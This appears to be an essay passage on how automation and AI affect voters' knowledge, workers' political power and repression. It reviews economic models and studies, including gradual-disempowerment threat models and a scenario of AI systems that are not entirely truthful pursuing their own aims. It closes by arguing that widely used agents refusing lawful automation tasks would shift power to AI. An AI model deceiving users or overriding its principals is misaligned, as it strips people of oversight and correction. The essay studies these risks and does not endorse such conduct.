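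Work that combines fields is slower. Bonomi calculates that if a task takes 1 unit of labour when it involves one field, 1.5 for two fields and 2 for three, the cheapest way to run the port is to have 48% of the workers specialise, 36% coordinate two fields and 16% coordinate all three.

These workers also vote, and in the model a voter needs some knowledge of every field a policy involves to understand it. Expertise in one field can't make up for ignorance of another. A customs specialist can judge a new inspection rule better than any coordinator, but a plan to expand the port involves all three fields, so only someone who knows a little about each can judge it. Specialists as a group do as well as coordinators on policies that involve a single field, because the experts in that field make up for the specialists who don't know it. The coordinators' advantage comes entirely from policies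 that combine fields.

### From understanding to better government

Two candidates then compete for office by deciding how much effort to put into designing good policies. Every voter wants better policy, but voters who understand less make larger mistakes about which candidate offers it. If a voter's understanding is b, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the candidates' efforts are e₁ and e₂, the chance of voting for the first candidate is

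e₁ᵇ / (e₁ᵇ + e₂ᵇ)

If one candidate works twice as hard as the other, a voter with an understanding of 0.2 supports the harder-working candidate about 53% of the time, while a voter with an understanding of 0.8 does so about 64% of the time. Candidates therefore gain more from good policy when voters understand more. In equilibrium, policy quality equals B^ε, where B is the average understanding of all voters and ε, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly policy quality responds to B.

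Bonomi cites some evidence for this step. James Snyder and David Strömberg found in 2010 that where the local press covered members of Congress less, voters knew less about them and the members did less work for their constituents. But that study is about knowing what a politician does, which is easier than knowing whether a policy will work.

Society's welfare in the model is

Y + log Y + ε log B

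The first term is people's private income, which the model sets equal to output. The second is the value of the public budget, which grows with output, though each extra unit adds less. The third is the value of the better policies politicians produce when voters understand more.

### Why wages leave out the civic value of knowledge

All jobs in the model pay the same wage when markets are competitive, so workers have no financial reason to choose one that teaches them more about public policy. A worker who gave up income to become a better-informed voter would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with the rest of the country. Firms face the same problem. Even a firm owned by its workers couldn't keep its jobs broad for the sake of democracy, because a few workers could leave, set up a more efficient firm and earn more while barely affecting the government.

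Firms therefore choose whatever organisation produces the most. Broader jobs would be better for society only if

ε log(B/B_M) > (Y_M − Y) + log(Y_M/Y)

Y_M is the output that competition produces, and B_M is the best average understanding possible at that output. Y and B are the same quantities when jobs are broader. The left side is the gain from better policy, and the right side is the private income that people lose plus the loss from a smaller public budget.

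The port example shows how this condition can hold. Suppose ε is 0.5, the port is the whole economy and every policy involves all three fields. Under competition, only the 16% of workers who coordinate all three fields understand policy at all. Their understanding is 0.5, because combining three fields is hard even for them, so the average is 0.08. Now suppose they also take over coordinating two fields. People who know all three fields become 57% of the workforce, and average understanding rises to 0.29. Output falls by 11% because they work more slowly. The left side of the condition is 0.64 and the right side is 0.16, so the market has made jobs too narrow.

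If every policy involved a single field, specialists would understand policy as well as coordinators on average, and the market's organisation of work would be the best one. Bonomi shows that the loss from leaving the decision to the market grows as more policies combine fields. Climate and pandemic policies combine many fields, but nobody has measured what share of policies do, so we can't tell from the model how over-specialised any real economy is.

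### Broader jobs or broader training

A planner in the model has two ways to improve voters' understanding. One is to delegate less, as in the port example, so that more people do coordinating work. The other is to train specialists in fields they don't need for their jobs. Workers can learn only a limited amount, so specialists who learn about other fields become less skilled in their own.

If the port's specialists devote 10% of their knowledge to each of the other two fields, their work takes 25% longer and output falls by the same 11%. But average understanding rises only to 0.15, because a voter's grasp of a policy depends on the field they know least about. Bonomi proves that delegating less is at least as good as wider training when policy benefits everyone equally, the fields are equally important and the cost of combining them rises steadily. The planner should start with the broadest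 work that firms would otherwise delegate.

### When politicians can choose who benefits

Wider training becomes more attractive when politicians can direct spending to particular groups. Suppose 80% of voters have narrow jobs and an understanding of 0.2, while 20% have coordinating jobs and an understanding of 0.8. The coordinators' votes respond more to what a candidate offers them, so they receive four times as much targeted spending per person. An equal division would do more good, because extra spending is worth more to people who receive less.

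Training the specialists reduces this inequality even if their jobs stay narrow. Bonomi gives an example in which, under the best organisation of work, every group except the top coordinators gets more training than its jobs require.

Another option is to leave work as it is and give better-informed people more votes. In the model, this is the right policy if all public services benefit everyone equally. But if politicians can target some of the spending, better-informed voters' favoured recipients also get more of it. The planner therefore gives better-informed groups extra votes if f, the share of public services that politicians can target, is smaller than ε, and fewer votes than other people if f is larger. The model leaves out most of the usual reasons for equal votes, such as protecting people from mistreatment by those who govern them, so it is a weak basis for changing voting rights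 in either direction.

Better-informed people could also explain policies to everyone else, but they may have a reason not to. Suppose the coordinators could publish an analysis, at no cost, that would raise the specialists' understanding from 0.2 to 0.3. Average understanding would rise from 0.32 to 0.40. The coordinators would benefit from better policy, but their targeted spending per person would fall from 2.5 times the average to twice the average. Their net gain is

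(ε − f) × log(0.40/0.32)

With ε at 0.5, the coordinators gain 0.045 from publishing their analysis if f is 0.3 and lose 0.045 if f is 0.7. In the second case they don't publish, although society as a whole would be better off if they did. This assumes that the coordinators decide as a group. In practice, a journalist or academic can build a career on explaining policy even if other well-informed people would prefer silence.

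### Which work firms automate

AI can change voters' understanding by changing which jobs people do. Take the same economy, with 80 units of narrow work and 20 units of coordinating work. Suppose firms have enough AI to take over 10 units of either kind, and everyone it displaces finds work in the remaining jobs. Output rises by 11% whichever kind the AI takes over, because the economy now needs 90 units of human labour to do what used to take 100.

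| | Before AI | AI does 10 narrow units | AI does 10 coordinating units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow work left to people | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Coordinating work left to people | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Average understanding | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

If ε is 0.5, policy quality is the square root of average understanding. Policy quality is then about 12% higher when AI takes over narrow work than when it takes over coordination, with no loss of output.

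Even with the worse choice, these voters are no worse off than they were before AI. Policy quality falls by about 9%, but the public budget grows by 11%, so public services improve slightly. Bonomi also finds conditions under which further automation reduces public services or welfare.

Firms have no reason to consider voters' understanding of policy when they decide what to automate. Suppose the same AI could replace 10.1 units of coordinating work instead of 10. Firms would automate coordination and gain 0.1% in output, but policy quality would be about 11% lower than if they had automated narrow work. Bonomi proves that a small enough cost advantage always leads firms to the worse choice, provided that coordinators understand policy better than specialists and that either kind of work could absorb all the AI. A smaller cost advantage reduces the gain in output without reducing the loss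 of understanding.

A Pigouvian charge on automating coordination could correct this in principle, but the candidates in the model would have no reason to impose one. Each wins half the time however much voters understand, and better-informed voters only make both candidates work harder.

### Whether people learn about policy at work

Two surveys give some support to the first step in the argument, that people's jobs affect what they know. In the Netherlands, the LISS panel asked people about parental leave and other family policies. Bonomi compared each person's answers across questions and found that people did better on questions closer to what they needed to know for their jobs. The average share of correct answers was 49%, and a one-standard-deviation increase in closeness was associated with an increase of 1.63 percentage points.

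The European Central Bank's Consumer Expectations Survey asked people eight questions about inflation and the bank's own role. In the 2022–2025 surveys, people who supervised a team scored 2.57 points higher than otherwise similar people who did not. People who contributed to investment or strategy decisions had the same advantage. When Bonomi compared the same person in years with different duties, the difference fell to 1.30 points. This suggests that about half of the original difference reflects who gets these duties rather than what they learn from them.

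Bonomi treats both results as descriptive. Even the results from comparing the same person over time could reflect employers promoting people who had recently become better informed. The surveys also don't measure how people vote or how politicians respond.

The automation example also requires people's knowledge to change when their jobs do. Coordinators who move to narrow jobs will probably remember a lot about how the system fits together. If they all kept what they knew, average understanding would stay at 0.32 until younger workers began to replace them. Bonomi lists this among the open questions.

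### Losing the jobs that train coordinators

In the example, automating narrow work raises average understanding only because the displaced workers find other jobs, some as coordinators. If they stayed unemployed and kept an understanding of 0.2, the average would remain at 0.32. If they also lost what they had learned at work, the average would fall to 0.30.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites early evidence that junior workers have done worse than senior ones in occupations more exposed to AI. If junior work is mostly narrow, firms may be automating the kind of work that, in Bonomi's model, is better for voters' understanding. But junior workers are also the ones who would normally become coordinators.

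In Ide's model, novices learn skills that are hard to write down by working beside an expert. In return they accept low wages, but wages can't fall below zero and nobody will lend against skills a novice has yet to learn. When AI takes over routine tasks, the best experts need fewer novices, and the others go to work for less skilled experts. Economic growth can then slow even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. Growth can instead speed up if AI lets each expert supervise many more projects, since the best experts may then take on more novices.

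Ide studies growth rather than elections, but if people learn to coordinate in the same way, automating narrow work could improve voters' understanding now and reduce it a generation later.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Bonomi's model does not let voters ask AI for help, as real voters can. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Americans who used ChatGPT to research their midterm ballots and even to choose candidates. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports survey evidence that as many as 13% of eligible voters in the United Kingdom used chatbots shortly before the 2024 election for political information relevant to their vote.

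In the automation example, if firms automate coordination, chatbots would need to raise specialists' understanding only from 0.2 to 0.26 to bring the average back to 0.32.

Luettgau and colleagues also asked 1,147 people to research topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones. The estimated difference between the groups was close to zero, but the trial was too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage for either method. Chatbot users finished 6–10% faster. In a separate trial, instructing the chatbot to be persuasive or to agree with the user had no detectable effect on what people believed.

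In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher ran an experiment with 1,463 California voters before the November 2024 election. Some used a chatbot that drew on the state's official guide to ballot measures, and the rest used the guide itself. The chatbot improved accuracy on in-depth questions by 18%, and its users were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. A week later, without access to either source, the two groups did equally well on a similar quiz and gave equally good explanations of how they planned to vote.

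This lack of lasting knowledge might not matter much for elections, because a voter can consult a chatbot while filling in a ballot at home. There is also some evidence that AI helps voters choose. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes research in which people who used AI chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences than people who used their preferred source of election information did.

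Neither experiment required people to work out how a policy would affect several parts of an economy at once, which is the problem that concerns Bonomi. Californians could find the answers to the in-depth questions by reading further into the guide, and the British trial tested belief in individual statements. AI might be especially useful for working out those combined effects, since one system can draw on knowledge of customs, terminals and railways together. But a voter would still have to know what to ask and when to distrust the answer. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were getting some facts about voting wrong before the 2026 midterms.

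The benefits may also be uneven, which matters if politicians direct spending to the voters who understand most. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a chatbot that advises voters, found that people who already used chatbots often reported learning more. But Ash and colleagues found that their chatbot made getting information seem like less effort to people who had known little about the measures, as long as they learned how well they had done with it.

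Relying on AI could eventually reduce what everyone knows. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model people who add to a shared stock of knowledge when they learn for their own purposes. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who works through a difficult case, which helps the patient and adds slightly to what other doctors know. If an AI system supplies the diagnosis instead, the patient still benefits but nothing is added to the shared stock, and the system's advice gets worse as that stock declines.

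In the model, general knowledge eventually disappears if AI advice is accurate enough and people respond by making much less effort to learn. This second learning externality could affect coordinators as much as specialists. The effect depends on how sharply people cut back, which the experiments with voters are too short to measure. Beyond some point, more accurate advice makes society worse off in the model, while better ways of pooling what people have learned always help.

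## Delegating work and decisions to AI systems

When a firm automates coordinating jobs, its former coordinators may end up knowing less about policy. The firm also needs them less, which could reduce their political power more than the lost knowledge does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's work, taxes, spending and cooperation. Delegating people's work or decisions to AI systems weakens that dependence a little each time. This can happen without anyone intending the overall result and without the AI systems seeking power.

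People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also simply because institutions need them as workers, consumers and soldiers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Firms therefore mostly make things that people want, and people mostly have the money to buy them. A government that wants a productive economy has a reason to educate its workers, and one that wants an army has to keep its soldiers reasonably loyal. Kulveit and colleagues think this influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

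If work and decisions were delegated to AI systems, most people would lose what Acemoglu and Robinson call de facto power. If AI can do strikers' jobs, they keep the right to strike but lose most of the leverage it gave them. Firms find it hard to hold back from delegating, because a firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Governments face similar pressure from rival states.

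People might become richer under these conditions while losing influence over what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI-run businesses could bid up the prices of land and energy until many people couldn't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction. That is a much stronger claim than that people would lose bargaining power, because it requires every owner and government to let the process continue long after the harm is obvious.

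### How far delegation has gone

Companies and public bodies already delegate judgement as well as routine work to AI systems. The November 2026 draft of *AI Behavioral Science* describes systems that help judges and doctors reach decisions, and others that drive passengers without direct human supervision. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes systems that screen job applicants, make loan decisions and trade in financial markets with little human involvement. The layoffs at Block and Salesforce are further examples.

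Recruitment shows why a firm might also remove the person who checks the system. According to research cited in *AI Behavioral Science*, AI generally performs as well as or better than human recruiters, and managers who discount its advice make worse hires. But delegation doesn't always help. When employers used AI to draft job advertisements, they posted more advertisements, but the quality was lower and matches didn't improve.

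These examples don't measure how much control people have given up. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital. A count of layoffs would miss a company that kept all its staff but let AI make its investment decisions.

### Labour, taxes, spending and obedience

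The evidence that labour gives people political power is fairly good. American right-to-work laws are one example, although they weakened unions without making the work itself less valuable. But according to Alston and Ferrie, planters in the American South stopped opposing federal welfare once they no longer needed cotton pickers. Workers can therefore gain rights as their labour loses economic value, at least when other powerful people want those rights to expand.

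Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about taxes on rentier states, whose governments get most of their money from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without asking the public for much. If most revenue came from taxing AI companies, other governments might become less responsive to their citizens too. Oil states are an imperfect guide, because many were undemocratic before they had oil. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that existing institutions matter a lot. But Norway's government still needs its citizens to work, which a government in a fully automated economy might not.

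Consumers' influence over companies depends on who receives the income from AI. A retired person or a shareholder can boycott a company as effectively as a worker with the same money. If a few owners received nearly all the income, companies would mostly compete to please them.

Governments also need soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders. These people can refuse, and a government that mistreats the population they come from risks losing their support. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance and weapons to weaken both constraints. How obedience gives governments power is well understood in general, but it is much less clear how many people an automated police force would still need.

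### A revolt against owners of machines

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor gain from a revolt if the rich's share of income is larger than the share the revolt would destroy. AI could change both shares. Suppose it raises the rich's share from 60% to 80%. If a revolt would still destroy 40% of income, the poor's gain from revolting doubles from 20% to 40% of pre-revolt income. But if the new economy depended on data centres, and wrecking them in a revolt destroyed 85% of income, revolting would reduce what the poor receive from 20% to 15% of pre-revolt income. The theory alone therefore doesn't determine whether AI makes revolt more attractive.

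Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, also let the chance of success vary. Firms decide which tasks to give to machines, and then some workers get the opportunity to revolt. Each has only a rough idea of how strong the regime is and joins only if enough others seem likely to. If the revolt succeeds, the workers take over the owners' capital. In the simplest version, the chance that the owners keep it is

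wages / (β × income from capital)

where β measures how attractive a successful revolt is. Each firm is too small to affect this chance noticeably, so it ignores the risk that its automation creates for every other owner.

A government that served only the owners would therefore want to slow automation. It would multiply the owners' income by their chance of keeping it, and income from capital cancels out:

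expected income from capital = wages / β

So if this government's only tool is limiting automation, it does best for owners by maximizing total wages. Rulers have sometimes acted on similar concerns. The Roman emperor Vespasian reportedly rewarded an engineer for finding a cheap way to move heavy columns, but refused to use it because it would have taken work from the poor.

The government can also tax incomes to pay for public services that workers would lose by revolting, or it can pay for repression. The table applies the model's formulas to invented numbers. There are 50 units of labour, β is 4, and workers value public services at three times their cost. Repression uses up 60% of output and leaves a 5% chance of a successful revolt.

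| Owners' expected income | 50 units of capital | 200 units of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Firms automate freely | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Government limits automation | 16.5 | 25.6 |
| Government limits automation and redistributes | 23.0 | 50.8 |
| Government represses | 20.3 | 77.5 |

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, redistribution is best for capital owners when there are 50 units of capital. The government taxes incomes at 37% and lets machines do about 40% of tasks, whereas firms would choose half. With 200 units, the tax rises to 45% and the owners still have only about an even chance of keeping their capital, so they prefer repression. Automation and repression are complements because more automation makes redistribution more expensive, while repression costs the same share of output. A government that represses workers also no longer has to limit automation to keep them content.

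If capital keeps growing, the government eventually represses whenever

β > α / [4(1 − χ)(1 − R)]

Here α is how much workers value public services relative to their cost, χ is the chance that a revolt succeeds despite repression, and R is the share of output that repression costs. The right side is about 2 in the example. Even if repression cost 80% of output, the right side would be just under 4, and the owners would still eventually choose repression.

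That conclusion depends heavily on how poorly redistribution works in the example. Once machines do nearly everything, even the best taxes and services leave the owners with a 62.5% chance of losing their capital, so spending almost any amount on safety seems worthwhile. With β below 2, redistribution would last. Repression might also cost more as inequality rose if soldiers and police sympathised with workers or demanded higher pay, which would make it less attractive as automation spread.

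In an extension, workers begin with a democracy and tax incomes as heavily as they can. As capital grows, owners come to prefer a coup if the tax rate is above 1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R). This threshold is 62% in the example, but it would fall to 24% if AI reduced the cost of repression from 60% of output to 20%. Workers could promise lower taxes to prevent a coup, but the owners would have little reason to believe them.

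Governments responded in different ways in Acemoglu and colleagues' historical examples. The Mexican state repressed miners who feared displacement, while the American authorities found new ways to compensate miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943. The model helps explain why a government might choose either response, but Acemoglu and colleagues say that systematic evidence on the political effects of automation would still be very valuable.

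### Facial recognition and unrest in China

China provides some evidence that AI can make repression easier. *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, combines about a decade of data on AI firms, government procurement contracts and social unrest across the country, and finds that local unrest led governments to buy more facial-recognition technology. The study was published in a journal in 2023, so it describes an earlier generation of AI.

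The larger argument is that autocracy and innovation can strengthen each other, because the technology helps the government stay in power and government demand helps firms develop AI that has other uses. MIT Economics' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* quotes another economist describing a feedback loop between using facial recognition to suppress unrest and developing AI models. This resembles the Medici circle, except that the firm gains from the government's power instead of acquiring its own. An engineer who improves a camera system for a commercial customer may also be improving one that the police will use.

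The researchers then studied China's exports of facial recognition, which could spread the same methods to other governments. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the earlier study when they suggest that AI could make repression easier in their model. But China was already an autocracy when its police bought these systems. The earlier study is good evidence that AI can help an autocratic government, but much weaker evidence that surveillance would bring down an established democracy.

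### Whether people could keep control without their jobs

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of informal notes, argues that if AI did all the work and nobody earned a wage, people would still own the machines and receive the income from capital. They could have AI invest it for them. If AI systems were somehow paid, competition between them might push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. On this view, the more likely danger is that a few people will control nearly everything.

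This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose economic power, but it is much less reassuring for people who own nothing. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) describes a model in which automation raises total consumption but reduces that of low-skilled people with little wealth. Protecting them requires wider ownership, transfers or some other way to share the gains. In one of the model's scenarios, stopping automation altogether cuts total consumption by about 15% and the capital stock by nearly 40%.

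Redistribution could in principle be much cheaper. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) derives ways to share the gains among workers without slowing AI adoption or reducing growth. The political problem is harder. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people who live on government payments depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Redistribution would solve an economic problem by making people rely more on politics when they might be losing political influence.

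Depending on public transfers need not go badly. Retired people do little paid work and receive large public pensions in many democracies, partly because they vote. But governments that pay pensions still rely on the workers who fund them, and those workers expect to retire too. A good outcome would be much less certain if the whole population lived on transfers.

Institutions that people create while they have leverage might survive after they lose it. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) calls the welfare state a commitment technology because it makes concessions harder to withdraw after the threat that prompted them has passed. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the socialist party he was competing with. The commitment argument suggests that workers should secure ownership rights or guaranteed payments before AI replaces most of them.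 But laws last only as long as they have enough support, and the owners in Acemoglu and colleagues' model overthrow democracy when its taxes become too expensive.

People could also withhold something else, such as their data. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users bargain together over the data that AI companies use. A single writer has little bargaining power, because information is easy to copy and other writers can supply something similar. A large group could demand payment or limits on how companies use its work. Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation alone would be enough, partly because AI companies have so much political influence. Collective bargaining would create a new source of de facto power, but only while AI companies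 needed new information from people, and only if members could stop companies from getting the same data elsewhere.

Votes may still be enough while elections are fair and voters care about the subject, and the AI industry's poor results in the 2026 midterms are an encouraging sign. But most adults still had jobs and most soldiers were still human at the time, so those results don't show whether votes would be enough if that changed.

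### Acemoglu and the economists who doubt the danger

Angelo (2026), in *The Nobel laureate who cowrote ‘Why Nations Fail’*, reports Acemoglu's warning that American democracy will not survive without change, and his view that President Trump is a symptom of problems that began years earlier. IFOW's *Reclaiming democracy from the market* (2026) summarises an interview in which Acemoglu connects the protection of democracy with meaningful work and community life. This concern is broader than revolt, because people who lose good jobs might lose trust in public institutions long before anyone considers a coup.

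Some of the disagreement is about how much work AI will replace. One of Acemoglu's models, cited in *AI Behavioral Science*, estimated that AI would add less than one percentage point to economic growth over a decade. The model considered only what AI could automate at the time, and AI has improved greatly since. Models in which AI also speeds up research predict far larger changes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios and says they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

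Comparative advantage gives another reason for doubt. Even if AI were better at every task, it would not be free, so firms would still employ people for the tasks where they were least far behind. This is a good argument that people will have jobs, but it doesn't guarantee that the jobs will give them much influence. A worker can't charge more than about a dollar for something AI does equally well for a dollar, and someone that easy to replace gains little from threatening to leave.

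The Economist has criticised Acemoglu too. In *The Economist versus Acemoglu*, Ozturk argues that the dispute goes well beyond Acemoglu's theory of institutions and the productivity of AI, and connects it to inequality, weaker labour and the concentration of technology. These trends could harm democracy even if AI replaced far fewer jobs than Kulveit and colleagues expect, but AI would then be only one cause among several.

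### What an obedient AI system leaves out

Externality theory helps explain why reliable AI would not be enough to solve the problem. In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system does what its operator wants, from social alignment, in which it also accounts for its effects on other people. An AI agent that handles customer calls exactly as the company asked is directly aligned, but it may still impose costs on people who had no part in the decision. Korinek and Balwit conclude that better engineering can't settle such conflicts without rules for developers and operators, and perhaps for the AI systems themselves.

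In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues also let firms create new tasks for workers. Firms create too few, because new tasks lower the risk of revolt for all owners while each firm bears the cost of its own. This is an argument for subsidising such tasks as well as taxing automation. However, new tasks do not change the point at which the government turns to repression.

It is less clear whose losses a regulator should count. In this model, automation harms other owners by raising the risk that they lose their capital in a revolt, which would benefit the workers. A charge that made firms account for that risk would protect the owners' political position, while a charge based on workers' lost influence would serve a different purpose, even if both slowed automation.

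Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and using some of the money to support human participation in important sectors. They expect such measures to be temporary, because the more income a rule costs, the more people gain by evading it. A country that acted alone could also fall behind. This risk is worse than with a pollution tax, because a country that refuses to tax automation may gain military as well as economic power.

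### When nobody gains the power

An economist using Acemoglu and Robinson's model of reform has to know who has gained power and what they want. For example, Chilean landlords wanted conservative governments, and English merchants wanted limits on the crown. If an AI system takes over lending decisions from bank officers, it isn't obvious who has gained power.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, because of what the systems do and without claiming that they are persons. This helps identify when a system has replaced human judgement. But a bank that can easily correct or switch off its lending system probably still has power over its lending. It may have lost that power if it can no longer understand the system's decisions or compete without it, even if the bank's managers are legally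 in charge.

An economist could try to infer an AI system's apparent goals from its behaviour. *AI Behavioral Science* describes experiments in which researchers offer AI models choices about sharing money, taking risks or cooperating, then look for the goal that would best explain the answers. The result holds only for the situations and prompts tested, and the model may change before the next test. A landlord's interest in cheap labour was much more stable. Interacting systems can also produce an outcome that none of them would have chosen alone.

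Political economists can explain some outcomes that nobody wants, as in the earlier example of a thousand people whose sensible choices left them all worse off. Firms or states would be in a similar position if fear of their rivals led them to give up control to AI systems. They would all gain from an agreement if they knew the danger and could trust one another.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether the most powerful people would fail to reach an agreement to keep humans in control. If only a few dozen people ran the leading governments and AI companies, and they had truthful AI advisers, they would have the reason and the means to cooperate. It roughly estimates that all humans losing control despite technically aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is one person's judgement, but the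 reasoning fits most of political economy, in which someone usually benefits from a shift in power.

The same notes also sketch how this could happen. In their scenario, about 20 leading AI companies operate in several rival blocs, and their systems are useful but not entirely truthful. People become used to letting AI pursue its own aims and prefer products that play down the long-term risks. Those who object start fewer AI companies, so their share of wealth shrinks. Eventually few people with any influence want to stop the process. Standard models of political power are poorly suited to this scenario because they usually take preferences as given. If people come to welcome an outcome they would once have feared, a measure of harm based on their preferences could show no loss.

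Other things besides human control are also worth protecting. The notes argue that well-aligned AI could govern more competently and less selfishly than people do, so handing over a decision might help the people it affects. That seems right for many individual decisions. Giving up the power to reclaim those decisions is riskier, because people could not then correct a mistake about whether the AI was aligned.

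### One instruction among millions

Suppose a manager saves the company $100 by having an AI agent answer a week of customer emails that a temporary worker would otherwise have answered. In a country of 10 million people, the political harm would outweigh this saving if the harm averaged more than a thousandth of a cent per person. The harm to each person can therefore be too small to notice even when the total exceeds the saving.

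The agent has no realistic way to estimate the political effect. The worker might find a better job or none at all. The company might be a small firm that is weakening a dominant competitor. If it doesn't automate, a rival may do so next month. The agent can't even tell whether the effect is harmful. That would take the same evidence that economists have struggled to find for unions, banks and threshing machines, and the email instructions would contain almost none of it.

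A single model may receive millions of similar instructions, so how it responds could have a large effect. But if a widely used model refused them, it would be deciding how quickly the economy automates, which nobody elected it or its developer to do. The refusal would also move power from people to an AI system. For an ordinary, lawful task, doing the work seems more respectful of human control than refusing because of a guess about how much the task contributes to a national trend.

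Some instructions to an AI agent have an obvious effect on who holds power. An agent might be asked to identify protesters from camera footage, hide an automated decision from a regulator, or remove the only official who can overrule the system. Because the effect on power is part of the task, the agent can see a reason to refuse, or to ask who authorised the task, without a theory of the whole economy.

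For everything else, a government could impose a charge, such as a $30 tax on each automated task. An agent comparing costs would take the tax into account even if it knew nothing about politics. Someone would still have to estimate the harm and persuade a legislature to act on it. AI developers could help with the estimate by publishing totals of the work and decisions their customers delegate, since they can see patterns across millions of instructions that no single agent or employer can.
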